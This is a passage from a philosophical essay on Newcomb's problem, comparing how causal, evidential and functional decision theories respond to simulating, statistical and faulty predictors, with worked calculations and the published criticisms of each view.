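The two-call program assumes that Omega runs S and reads the result without error. Wei Dai allowed for other predictors by writing Omega as a separate function, Omega_Predict, which takes S as its input. His example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads.

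To know what her answer on heads is worth, the agent has to examine Omega_Predict to work out how accurate it is. Dai says she should pay if returning "give $100" makes a prediction of "give $100" more likely by a large enough margin. Paying costs her $100 on heads and raises her chance of getting $10,000 on tails by s. Since heads and tails are equally likely, an agent who values every dollar equally should pay if s is above 0.01.

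Newcomb's problem requires the same inspection. If Omega_Predict is the lazy predictor, whose only instruction is to return "two", nothing S does can alter the prediction. If the function runs S and occasionally garbles the answer, s falls somewhere between 0 and 1. Omega's record is evidence about which function the agent is facing, but she needs to know how the function's result varies with the output of S. A human agent can't read Omega's code. In the forum discussion of UDT, the working assumption was that Omega had already given the agent enough evidence to trust its account of how it works.

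Looking inside Omega can also cause an infinite regress. If S decides by running the entire program to see what it pays, that run includes Omega's call to S, which runs the entire program again, and so on. One LessWrong contributor avoided this by treating Omega as an oracle, an opaque function guaranteed to return whatever the agent will eventually choose. The agent substitutes "one" for the oracle's answer and calculates the payoff for taking one box, then substitutes "two" and calculates the payoff for taking both, without ever simulating the oracle. One-boxing pays more, so the agent chooses it. The contributor added that an ordinary simulator can replace the oracle once S decides this way, because a run of S now always finishes.

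Others in the discussion thought this made the modelling too easy. An agent who met Omega in real life would first have to discover that some part of the world returns her own future choice, and by Rice's theorem, no procedure can settle such questions for every program. They preferred an agent who sees that the world calls S twice, reasons about both calls without running them in full, and accepts that she may sometimes be wrong.

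Whether Omega is modelled as an oracle or a simulator also affects how much one-boxing proves. An oracle's answer matches the act by definition, so it is natural to draw an arrow from the act to the prediction, as Wolpert and Benford's Fearful does. With that arrow, even a causal decision theorist would take one box. The simulator is the harder and more useful case, because its prediction has an ordinary cause in the past and is linked to the present choice only because both come from S.

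### The copy written in as a constant

The calculation for the two-call program depends on writing the same letter in two places. Suppose that before the agent chose, Omega had stored a copy of her algorithm under the name S1. The first line could then read:

```
prediction = S1("Newcomb's problem")     # Omega runs its stored copy
```

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of UDT pointed out that this small change reverses the recommendation. The agent varies the output of S but now treats S1 as fixed. Two-boxing then yields K more than one-boxing whatever S1 returns, which is the dominance argument again.

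S1 is an exact copy of S, so whatever S actually returns, both programs describe the same events and pay the same amount. They differ only in what the agent would have received if S had returned something else. A decision theory is supposed to determine that counterfactual payoff, and the critic complained that UDT instead relies on whoever writes the program to supply it.

One reply was that the program belongs to the description of the problem, and the agent learns from evidence which program she is in. This doesn't help much, because evidence that Omega ran a copy of her algorithm fits both versions equally well. A better reply was to ask what it would mean for S1 and S to differ. If S1 must return whatever S returns, nobody can vary one while holding the other fixed. If S1 can return something else, Omega has simulated somebody else, and this is no longer the game the agent agreed to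 play.

That is a strong answer to anyone who treats S1 as unrelated to S, but causal decision theorists don't treat it that way. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) includes much of the referee report Schwarz wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of imagining an impossible situation, in which the agent's act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies that anyone does this. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function returns one-boxing, and he holds the contents of the box fixed because they are already settled.

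In terms of the program, Schwarz lets S return "one" while S1, which Omega copied from the agent as she actually was, still returns "two". We can coherently imagine this, so the two-call program does not prove that one-boxing is rational. It shows that the case for one-boxing rests on the assumption that an agent who varies her own output should vary the output of Omega's copy with it.

The distant calculators support part of this assumption, since their displays share something that the machines' physical histories leave out. Causal decision theorists already agree that one display is excellent evidence about the other, but they dispute that the agent should treat the shared result as up to her. The best argument for treating it that way is that the agent's deliberation is itself a run of S. Until she finishes, she doesn't know what either run returns, and no step in her reasoning could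 make the two runs return different results. Someone who thinks of choosing as controlling a physical act, here and now, will not find this argument sufficient.

### When Omega simulates a named algorithm

In another case that LessWrong writers worked through, the constant copy is the right model for only some players. Omega announces that it has simulated an agent running TDT in this same game, and that it filled the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box. It does this whatever algorithm the player uses. The first line of the program now calls TDT, and the second call is to the player's own S.

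For a player who runs TDT, Omega's simulation and her own choice are both calls to the same algorithm. Returning "one" pays M and returning "two" pays K, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent also takes one box, so Omega fills the opaque box for every player. For a player who runs CDT, the prediction is a constant that doesn't depend on her algorithm, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

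This is awkward for TDT, because its supporters often defend it by pointing to which agents end up richer. Yet the TDT player hasn't made a mistake. If her algorithm had returned "two", Omega would have left the opaque box empty for every player, and she would have gone home with $1,000. No TDT player can get more than $1,000,000 in this game, although other players can. If Omega simulated a CDT agent instead, the opaque box would be empty for everyone, and the TDT and CDT players would each take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

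In a variant, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The TDT player one-boxes and expects $500,000, since the box is full only if Omega simulated TDT. The CDT player takes both boxes and expects $501,000, so she again comes out ahead. But if CDT returned "one" in this game, the box would be full on either result of the toss, and she would get $1,000,000. Her algorithm costs each player about half a million dollars, though it costs her slightly less than the TDT player. Comparing their winnings is therefore a poor way to tell who chose well.

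People in the discussion disagreed about whether the original game is a fair test. One view is that it seems to meet the standard Yudkowsky used to defend Newcomb's problem, because Omega applies one rule to everyone and never checks how the player reasons. The other is that the players are not really facing the same problem, because the contents of the box depend only on the TDT player's output. The second view seems right. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem by arguing that an agent need only take one box predictably to get the high payout, but in the game with a named algorithm, nothing a CDT player does could change what she finds.

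The case also raises the question of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to be linked. Suppose Alice and Bob run identical code, except for a comment that names the program's owner and has no effect on what the program does. Omega announces that it simulated Alice's program playing this game. Alice recognizes the code as her own and takes one box. Bob sees that the simulated program's comment differs from his, so he concludes that Alice's program took one box and that he can safely take both.

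Bob's reasoning looks like cheating, but it can be sound. The comment changes nothing in the procedure, but it does change the input. Alice has learned that Omega simulated her, and Bob has learned that Omega simulated someone else, and one procedure can return different answers to different inputs. If Omega says only that it simulated an agent who decides in the same way as the player, Bob has nothing to tell him apart from the simulated agent, and he should take one box. (A player who can't tell herself apart from the simulated agent might even wonder whether she is that agent.)

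Two outputs are tied if the two procedures must return the same answer given what each has received, whether or not they run the same algorithm. Code that differs only in converting every sum into yen before comparing the options passes this test. It may be very hard to establish that two long programs must agree on a particular input without first finding out what each returns.

Schwarz thinks that FDT treats far too many things as depending on the output of the agent's algorithm. He gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, whereas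 CDT does not.

A commenter objected that the story undermines itself, since the father must have reasoned about the grandfather in the same way, and so on back. Schwarz replied, correctly, that the story is not contradictory, because he had meant the father's choice to be likely, not guaranteed. But the example works only if the father ran the same function on much the same input, and belonging to the same school of decision theory would not ensure this. If the match is that close, the man's situation has the structure of the two-call program, with his existence in place of the million. Anyone who accepts the calculation for Omega will find it hard to reject here, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt the calculation.

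### Supposing that an algorithm returns something else

Suppose that S returns "one". S is deterministic, so it couldn't return "two" on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 couldn't equal 7337. But to calculate the value of two-boxing, an FDT agent has to ask what would happen if S returned "two". The answer is a counterpossible, a conditional whose first part is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles, and say that the lack of a satisfactory account of them is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

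Schwarz has three objections to such suppositions. The first compares them to suppositions in mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT's suppositions work the same way, it is true that if S returned "two", the box would be empty, but also that it would hold a million, or a round square.

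His second objection is that an agent who supposes that S returns "two" would have incoherent probabilities. She presumably still believes the basic truths of arithmetic, or she could not calculate anything, and those truths imply that S returns "one". She would be certain of the premises and certain that their conclusion is false, which no ordinary probability function allows. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's standard theorem about rational preference applies to FDT, and the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

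The third objection is that it is unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT returns one answer to one problem and another answer to a second problem. If the agent imagines the first answer being different, does the second stay the same? If the second changes too, FDT could recommend an act because of benefits that come from a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably impossible. An FDT agent needs much less than a general theory of such reasoning, since she only has to ask how a prediction of her choice would differ if her algorithm had a different output. This describes an undecided agent reasonably well, since for all she knows her algorithm might return either answer. It is less convincing for an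 agent who can prove what her algorithm returns.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly such an agent can go wrong. She can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she wants as much money as possible. She searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If she finds one in which x is greater than y, she takes the 5. Otherwise she takes the 10. One such statement is "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

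1. Suppose that this statement had a proof. The agent would find it and take the 5.
2. She would then get 5, so the first half would be true.
3. She would not take the 10, so the second half would be true as well, because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false.
4. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this much herself.
5. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, you can prove the statement.

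The proof therefore exists, and an agent who searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5. More thought doesn't help her, because the statement is true of an agent who takes the 5. An agent who searched for proofs about Omega's boxes might likewise prove that one-boxing pays nothing, and so take both boxes. Demski and Garrabrant count reasoning about acts you can prove you won't take among the major open problems in decision theory.

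Schwarz suggests that FDT could avoid impossible suppositions by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, rather than that a particular function returned something else. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. Kocurek develops the idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my algorithm" can name one fixed function, or it can mean whichever function I use, just as "the tallest person in the room" would pick out someone else if different people had come. On the second reading, "my algorithm returns two" is false but possible. Kocurek thinks this reading gives the results that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. It also suits most people, who don't know which function describes their decisions.

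Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and concluded that it doesn't avoid the difficulty. She would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her had predicted the different function, and Yudkowsky and Soares saw no way to justify this without the original impossible supposition. This seems too pessimistic when Omega has examined the agent. If she had used a different algorithm all along, Omega would have examined that one, so the change would have causally affected the prediction. Their objection is stronger when the matching computation developed independently, like the calculator on the other side of the universe, because changing the agent's algorithm would not change that computation.

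The possible version also gives a one-boxer no new answer to Joyce's character Rachel. She already agrees that she would be richer if she had been a different kind of person, but she denies that this bears on what to do now. The impossible version was more ambitious, because it concerned what this very agent returns.

The problem of impossible suppositions also arises again for an agent who knows her own code. Kocurek points out that FDT's inventors wanted a theory for artificial agents, who may have access to their source code, and that a philosopher might become just as certain that she follows a particular theory. Such agents can't suppose that they use a different function without giving up something they know.

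Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even for them. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of counterpossibles, some of which use impossible worlds or causal graphs that contain mathematical facts. On the account Kocurek helped develop, an agent who supposes something impossible is temporarily reinterpreting her own words, much as one can ask what would follow if "not" worked differently. The theorist describing her keeps the usual meanings and laws of probability, which answers Schwarz's second objection. The account is incomplete because a vast number of reinterpretations are possible, and a reasonable agent would consider only a few.

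An agent facing Omega would have to find out which predictions vary with her output, and by how much. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but they know of no comparable method for the arrow from an algorithm's output to a prediction. In their treatment of Newcomb's problem, they draw that arrow by hand.

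## Prediction by category, by simulation and by faulty simulation

Whether that arrow belongs in the agent's model depends on how the predictor works. An early attempt to list the possibilities came from a LessWrong writer, cousin_it (2009), in *Formalizing Newcomb's*, who held that the paradox disappears once someone says concretely how Omega does it. The discussion produced names for five kinds of Omega:

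- A temporal Omega reads the choice from the future.
- A simulator Omega runs the agent's decision algorithm.
- A terminating Omega scans the agent and works out her choice without simulating everything.
- A singleton Omega does the same, but nobody could ever build a second one.
- A cheating Omega waits until the agent has chosen, then puts the money in the box by conjuring or some unknown power.

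With a temporal or a cheating Omega, the choice causes what is in the box, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box. The simulating Omega is the one in the two-call program. The terminating Omega was the most disputed. cousin_it thought it impossible, because an agent could build the same scanner, read the prediction and do the opposite. A commenter replied that this shows only that the scanner can't be perfect, and that one with 99.9999999 percent accuracy would work just as well. Yudkowsky said this was the Omega he had in mind. He doubted that people would be hard to predict, since they are strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, and anyone with an understandable reason for a choice is fairly easy to simulate in outline.

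The philosopher Toby Ord added stranger methods. Omega might decide at random whether to fill the box, then destroy the world whenever it was wrong. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, the survivors would always see a perfect record. Omega might also have guessed correctly a hundred times by luck.

Ord also traced the dispute over an Omega that calculates a deterministic agent's choice to the word "could". He takes "you could have taken one box" to mean that you would have done so if you had wanted to. If a small miracle changes the agent's desires just before she chooses, Omega has already made its prediction and can't have foreseen the miracle, so she should take both boxes. If her desires change before Omega makes its prediction, Omega would have predicted the new choice, so she should take one. Ord considered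 both readings equally valid, so the dispute would be partly about language.

### How a category predictor works

None of the five names fits a predictor who relies on statistics about groups of people, although this method needs no technology that people lack today. Neal describes how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could do it:

1. Choose some traits. Four yes-or-no questions (whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is shorter than 180 cm and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres) divide people into 16 categories.
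2. Sample the population to find what share of people each category holds.
3. Find out what share of each category takes one box. People's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to put a sample of them into what they believe is a real game, with faked evidence of a good record, and watch what they do.
4. For each category, choose a probability of predicting one-boxing, so that the predictions are equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.
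5. Compare the resulting accuracy with the figure that the people in the sample heard. If the two differ, repeat the exercise with a different figure until they match. The predictor can then tell later players the truth.

In Neal's example of a large and a small group, always predicting each group's more common choice is less accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor must predict one-boxing for members of the large group with probability 0.139. It then predicts correctly for 77 percent of each kind of player.

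The right probabilities can look odd. Suppose that a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 percent take one box, and that everyone else takes both. The best predictor that is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers predicts one-boxing for members of that category with 94 percent probability, although most of them take both boxes.

More traits allow better predictions but require more data. Twenty yes-or-no traits give over a million categories, far too many to sample one by one. But if the traits and the choice are related only in pairs, a standard statistical model can describe the population with 231 numbers instead of about two million. There is a little evidence that people's choices are predictable in this way. Shafir and Tversky, whose MIT program did not exist, found afterwards that a simple rule based on their participants' earlier answers would have correctly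 predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since they picked it using the same 40 people.

No step in the procedure runs the agent's algorithm. It also gives a simple explanation of why one-boxers end up richer, which the hundred players in Neal's example illustrate. Here the predictor always predicts the commoner choice in each group:

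| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 4 people, $0 each | 76 people, $1,000 each |
| Small group | 11 people, $1,000,000 each | 9 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Average over both groups | $733,333 | $106,882 |

One-boxers win on average over $600,000 more than two-boxers, but within each group two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. One-boxers are richer overall only because most of them belong to the small group, whose boxes the predictor fills. If a member of the large group switched to one box, she would still be in the large group and would leave with nothing instead of $1,000.

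### A lesion that changes how people decide

Neal thinks an agent should take both boxes against a category predictor. His argument starts from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. He knows of nobody who denies that the agent in that story should smoke. He then changes the story step by step until it becomes Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of EDT often say that their theory also permits smoking. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, a person who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the tickle being the craving. It does not apply to Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants money and has the same information about the game. If players still choose differently, the cause must lie in how they decide.

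Neal imagines a lesion that affects people's decision rules. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it, because a randomized trial found no difference in cancer rates between people assigned to smoke and people assigned to abstain. People with the lesion tend to reason as causal decision theorists do, and smoke, while people without it tend to reason in a way that leads them to abstain. No craving reveals the lesion in advance, so an agent's decision to smoke gives her new evidence that she probably has it. EDT now seems to recommend abstaining, but CDT still recommends smoking.

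Neal would smoke. He compares the agent to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. It would be strange for her to try to escape cancer by acting in ways she considers irrational.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT whose 2014 book Neal quotes, calls a lesion of this kind absurd. He argues that any realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion could not make them smoke by affecting which theory they use. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people would all use the same rule whether or not they had the lesion. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. He answers Eells by pointing out that people trying hard to be rational have used different rules in Newcomb's problem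 itself for decades. Both answers work, but the stipulation makes the story more artificial, and people's intuitions about it are weaker evidence than the nearly universal verdict on the ordinary lesion.

FDT gives the same advice as CDT about both lesions. In the discussion of cousin_it's list, someone raised a similar medical case, in which migraines tend to follow eating chocolate. A commenter proposed that a correlation creates a problem like Newcomb's only if it comes from a causal path through the agent's own reasoning, and said that no such path leads to the migraine. The altered lesion affects the agent's reasoning but causes the cancer by a separate route. The cancer would be the same whatever her algorithm returned, so the dependence strength s is 0.

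### One prediction for everyone

In Neal's next story, instead of predicting each player's choice, the predictor finds out what share of a population would take one box. If the share is more than half, the predictor fills the box for every player, and otherwise it leaves the box empty for everyone. The players know only that the share is either 80 percent or 20 percent.

An agent who considers the two figures equally likely, and herself a typical member of the population, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, the probability that 80 percent of people do so is

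(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the opaque one is empty with probability 0.8. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is $800,000 and that of two-boxing is $201,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

Yet in this game two-boxers are always richer than one-boxers. If most people take one box, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,001,000. If most people take both, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer $1,000. This is Neal's best argument against EDT, because one-boxers can't use the old taunt that two-boxers are not rich, even though EDT's calculation has the same form as before.

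It is harder to say what FDT recommends. Neal suggests that if the players are adults in Toronto, their choices might resemble one another because of the climate, shared genes or a book that many of them bought. None of these makes the contents of the box depend on one player's algorithm. But if most people in Toronto ran exactly the player's algorithm, its output would determine the majority choice, and s would be 1.

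### Norwegians and Italians

In the standard problem, one-boxers end up richer on average, so Neal tells another story, in which Norwegians and Italians have settled a town. Most of the Italians eat spaghetti and most of the Norwegians don't. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*, while the Italians are mostly Catholic and have all read *The Divine Comedy*. Some of the many differences between the groups may affect what people do with Newcomb's boxes, and others are irrelevant. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time. It may be using church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or restaurant orders, and you don't know which.

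As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, but you can only guess why. Perhaps reading *The Divine Comedy* inclines people to take one box or both, or perhaps discussing predestination does. Neal argues that if you knew the whole causal story, you would clearly do best to take both boxes, as the smoker does best to smoke. This holds for every story that might be true, so you should also take both boxes when you don't know which story is true.

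The philosopher John Pollock had made much the same argument in 2010, using a predictor that reads a gene. A player can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant she has, and so whether the box is full. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes whatever the result. She therefore has no reason to buy the test, and should take both boxes without it.

Ahmed rejects the last step. Taking one box is a sign that the box is full before the test, but after it the choice is no longer a sign of what the box contains. The player therefore faces a different problem after the test, and it can be right to take one box without the test and both boxes with it. Anyone who says this change can't matter because the causal facts stay the same has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

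Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. If half the players have each variant of the gene, those who know their variant and take both boxes receive $501,000 on average, as Pollock calculated. With an 80 percent accurate predictor, a player who doesn't know her variant and takes one box expects $800,000. So unless refusing the test is itself a sign of which variant she has, an EDT agent should refuse it even if it is free, and should pay a good deal to avoid hearing the result. Some supporters of EDT accept this, but most people will find it strange to avoid information that can do her no harm.

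Neal's argument from all the possible causal stories is the dominance argument applied to the history of the box instead of its contents, so it won't persuade someone who has already rejected dominance. In the town example, though, nobody can say that their intuitions fail because Omega is too strange to think about, since this predictor may only be keeping track of who orders spaghetti.

### Two ways for a simulation to go wrong

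The right choice under FDT can differ between a simulator and a category predictor even when both have exactly the same accuracy. Two short calculations, which are not results from the literature, illustrate this.

In one model, Omega simulates the agent exactly, but with probability e something reverses the result. Neal suggests a careless assistant who makes random mistakes when filling the boxes. If the agent's algorithm returns "one", Omega's side acts on "one" with probability 1 − e. If it returns "two", they act on "one" with probability e. The dependence strength is the difference:

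s = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With e = 0.1, the predictor is right 90 percent of the time and s is 0.8. Under FDT, one-boxing then gains 0.8M − K, or $799,000, more than two-boxing. A category predictor who is also right 90 percent of the time has an s of 0, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. With the careless assistant, FDT recommends one box until mistakes occur almost half the time, at e = 0.4995.

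In the other model, Omega makes no mistakes but simulates only some of the players. It simulates the agent with probability s, and otherwise guesses in a way that is independent of her algorithm, predicting one-boxing with probability g. The chance that it predicts one-boxing is then

s + (1 − s)g if her algorithm returns "one"

(1 − s)g if her algorithm returns "two"

The two differ by s, whatever g is. One-boxing therefore gains sM − K, which is positive once s exceeds 0.001. An Omega that simulates only one player in a hundred, and tosses a fair coin for the rest, is right 50.5 percent of the time. This is just above the 0.5005 that EDT requires. The table compares it with a category predictor who is right 90 percent of the time:

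| | Category predictor, 90 percent accurate | Occasional simulator, 50.5 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence strength s | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gain from one-boxing under EDT | $799,000 | $9,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing under FDT | −$1,000 | $9,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing under CDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box against either predictor, and a CDT agent takes both boxes against either. An FDT agent takes both boxes against the predictor with the excellent record, and one box against the predictor that barely does better than a coin flip. The FDT agent's choices make sense only to someone who cares why the predictions are correct, and will seem perverse to anyone who takes one box because of Omega's record.

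An agent seldom knows which method Omega is using. The second model also covers this uncertainty if s stands for her probability that Omega is simulating her and she thinks any other method would ignore her algorithm. If she is 99 percent sure that Omega only uses statistics, s is still 0.01 and FDT still recommends one box. In 2009 cousin_it reached a similar conclusion, saying that someone who doesn't know the method should divide her belief among the possible kinds of Omega, and that giving the temporal and simulator kinds a large share is a good enough reason to take one box. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of the usual $1,000, FDT would recommend one box only if she were more than 10 percent sure that Omega was simulating her.

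Omega's accuracy still matters to an FDT agent, but mainly as evidence of its method. Suppose the agent starts out 99 percent sure that Omega uses categories, and believes that categories are 90 percent accurate and simulation 99.99 percent. A category predictor would have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row, while a simulator would have a 99 percent chance. After seeing such a record, the agent should be more than 99 percent sure that Omega simulates. Neal also thinks that accuracy as high as 99.99 percent would require detailed simulation, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks mid-calculation.

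### How much of a person a model must contain

Some models fall between a table of categories and a full simulation, representing part of a person's reasoning and leaving out the rest. Soares imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who can't work out what you would draw but can easily work out whether you would take one box. Your drawing may depend on everything about you, down to your latest train of thought, while your choice of boxes may depend only on the small part of you that compares payoffs in simple games. Soares thinks that if Omicron can reason accurately about that part, your algorithm has already run inside her model, even though she has never simulated you.

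Similarly, someone checking whether 1331 is prime will test, among other things, whether 7 divides it, while someone else may want to know only whether 7 divides it. If both calculate correctly, they will get the same answer to that question, even though the first calculation is much longer and the second need not reproduce the rest of it.

This works best for people who settled long ago on a rule for such problems. Soares grants that the choice of someone still wavering depends on much more about her, including her temperament and the arguments she has just heard. A coarse model leaves those things out, so it may not follow her reasoning to the end. Omicron's s could therefore be close to 1 for a convinced player and close to 0 for a wavering one, even if Omicron happened to predict both correctly.

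The size of a model does not determine whether it follows a person's reasoning. Suppose Omicron has two index cards about a player. One records that the player compares causal effects, and Omicron uses it to work out what such a person would do under the rules of the game. The other records that the player is a philosophy student and that 80 percent of philosophy students take both boxes. Only the first card represents anything the player does when deciding. If Omicron changed the rules so that one-boxing had the better causal effects, she could make a new prediction from the first card, but she would need new data before she could use the second.

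A method that looks like statistics can also involve the agent's algorithm. One commenter on cousin_it's list suggested that Omega might read what people had written about the problem online. Someone who sincerely answers "what would you do?" has already run her algorithm on nearly the same question. If her algorithm returned a different answer now, she would probably have written a different answer then, and Omega would have read it.

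A category predictor's data may also include runs of the agent's algorithm. Neal's predictor collects its data by watching other people choose between the same boxes. If a tenth of them decide exactly as the agent does, then under FDT, supposing that her algorithm had a different output means supposing that they chose differently too. If the predictor makes one prediction for everyone, their different choice could change it when 45 percent of people take one box, because the tenth could turn those one-boxers into a majority, but not when 80 percent do.

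So setting s to 0 for category prediction assumes that the people in the data don't resemble the agent in how they decide. That is reasonable if they share only a town or a taste in food with her. But the break-even value of s is only 0.001, so an FDT agent who shared her way of deciding with even a small part of her category might have reason to take one box.

### When a sign becomes a predictor

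In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses FDT's advice about statistical predictors as an objection to the theory. In one of his examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only your nationality. In another, she has painted the transparent box your favourite colour so that you will struggle to leave it behind. He thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like these, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could simply accept this. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

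That is probably true of many one-boxers. Those who care about average winnings should follow EDT rather than FDT. But the winnings within each group are a good reason to distinguish the methods. A Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than a Scot who takes one, and taking one box doesn't make anyone Scottish. With an exact simulation, players whose boxes have the same contents all make the same choice, so no such comparison is possible.

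MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. Suppose that a gene gives people a tendency to take one box and also causes money to appear in the box through a purely physical process. This case is like the lesion problem, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent examines the gene, sees that it will make its carrier take one box, and puts in the money. She is making a prediction, so a supporter of FDT will presumably want to take one box. But it seems arbitrary for the gene's influence to matter so much more when it passes through another agent.

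MacAskill then describes a series of cases in which the physical process becomes slightly more complicated and more like an agent at each step, until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could determine what a person ought to do.

FDT has a good answer about the gene reader because it gives agents no special weight. If she looks the gene up in a table, her prediction depends on the carrier's algorithm no more than the lesion does, and s is 0 with or without her. If she uses the gene to work through the carrier's reasoning, she is doing something the physical route did not, so the change in advice is not arbitrary.

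For the series of cases, a supporter of FDT can reply that dependence comes in degrees. If s rises steadily from 0 at the start of the series to 1 at the end, the gain from one-boxing, sM − K, rises steadily from −$1,000 to $999,000. The advice switches at s = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. One-boxing is worse by $100 at 0.0009 and better by $100 at 0.0011, so an agent who misjudges her place in the series by one small step loses very little. Any theory that recommends the act with the higher expected value has a switch of this kind. EDT's comes where the accuracy passes 0.5005.

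This answers the objection wherever s rises steadily. It may rise steadily because the process runs the agent's algorithm only some of the time, because the process makes errors, or because the agent is unsure what the process does. But suppose that every process in the series is deterministic and the agent fully understands each one. Then each process either would have given a different result if her algorithm had returned something else, or would not. So s jumps from 0 to 1 at some step, and the gain from one-boxing jumps by a million dollars.

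CDT has jumps like this too. Moving a wire slightly can connect a switch to a lamp, which abruptly changes the causal effects of pressing the switch. Nobody holds this against CDT, because whether the wire makes contact is a plain physical fact. The objection therefore depends on whether there is a comparable fact about which algorithm a process runs.

MacAskill thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether Omega ran your algorithm, because that depends on how someone chooses to interpret Omega's symbols. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It may be calculating the negative of each answer. Or the people who use it may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it is doing the same calculation as ours. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is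 right. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, many physical processes each run many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match your algorithm, and if you supposed that the algorithm had a different output, you would have to suppose a different economy as well.

The foreign calculator is less of a problem than it seems, because anyone who knows how it uses the minus sign can tell from its screen what ours will show, and both screens depend on the same sum however we describe them. The meaning of Omega's internal symbols doesn't matter either, as long as the box would be full if the agent's algorithm returned "one" and empty if it returned "two".

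The economy is a harder case. A supporter of FDT can object that its match with the algorithm is contrived, because whoever drew it up would first have to work out what the algorithm returns and then pick economic events to fit. The objection seems right for far-fetched examples, but it does not yet provide a rule for telling a real match from an accidental one. Without such a rule, an agent can calculate s for a predictor whose workings she knows to include her algorithm, but can only guess at it for Omicron.

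## Whether the chooser might be the simulation

A second argument from simulation to one-boxing is one that a causal decision theorist can accept without adding a new kind of dependence. Suppose Omega predicts by running a simulation of the agent so detailed that it is conscious. The original, who will receive the money, and the copy in Omega's computer have the same memories, see the same room and work through the same arguments, so neither can tell which of them she is. Omega fills the opaque box only if the copy chooses one box. If she is the copy, taking one box therefore causes the million to be there.

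### How the argument arose

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, much as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He then imagines a chooser whose mind wanders from the boxes to a camp counsellor who once told him off for hiding candy bars under his bed. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

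To predict someone who might decide like that, Omega would have to predict everything else about him. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", borrowing from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. So Omega must be running a copy of him, and the chooser can't show that he is the original by pinching himself, because the copy would do the same and feel the same pinch.

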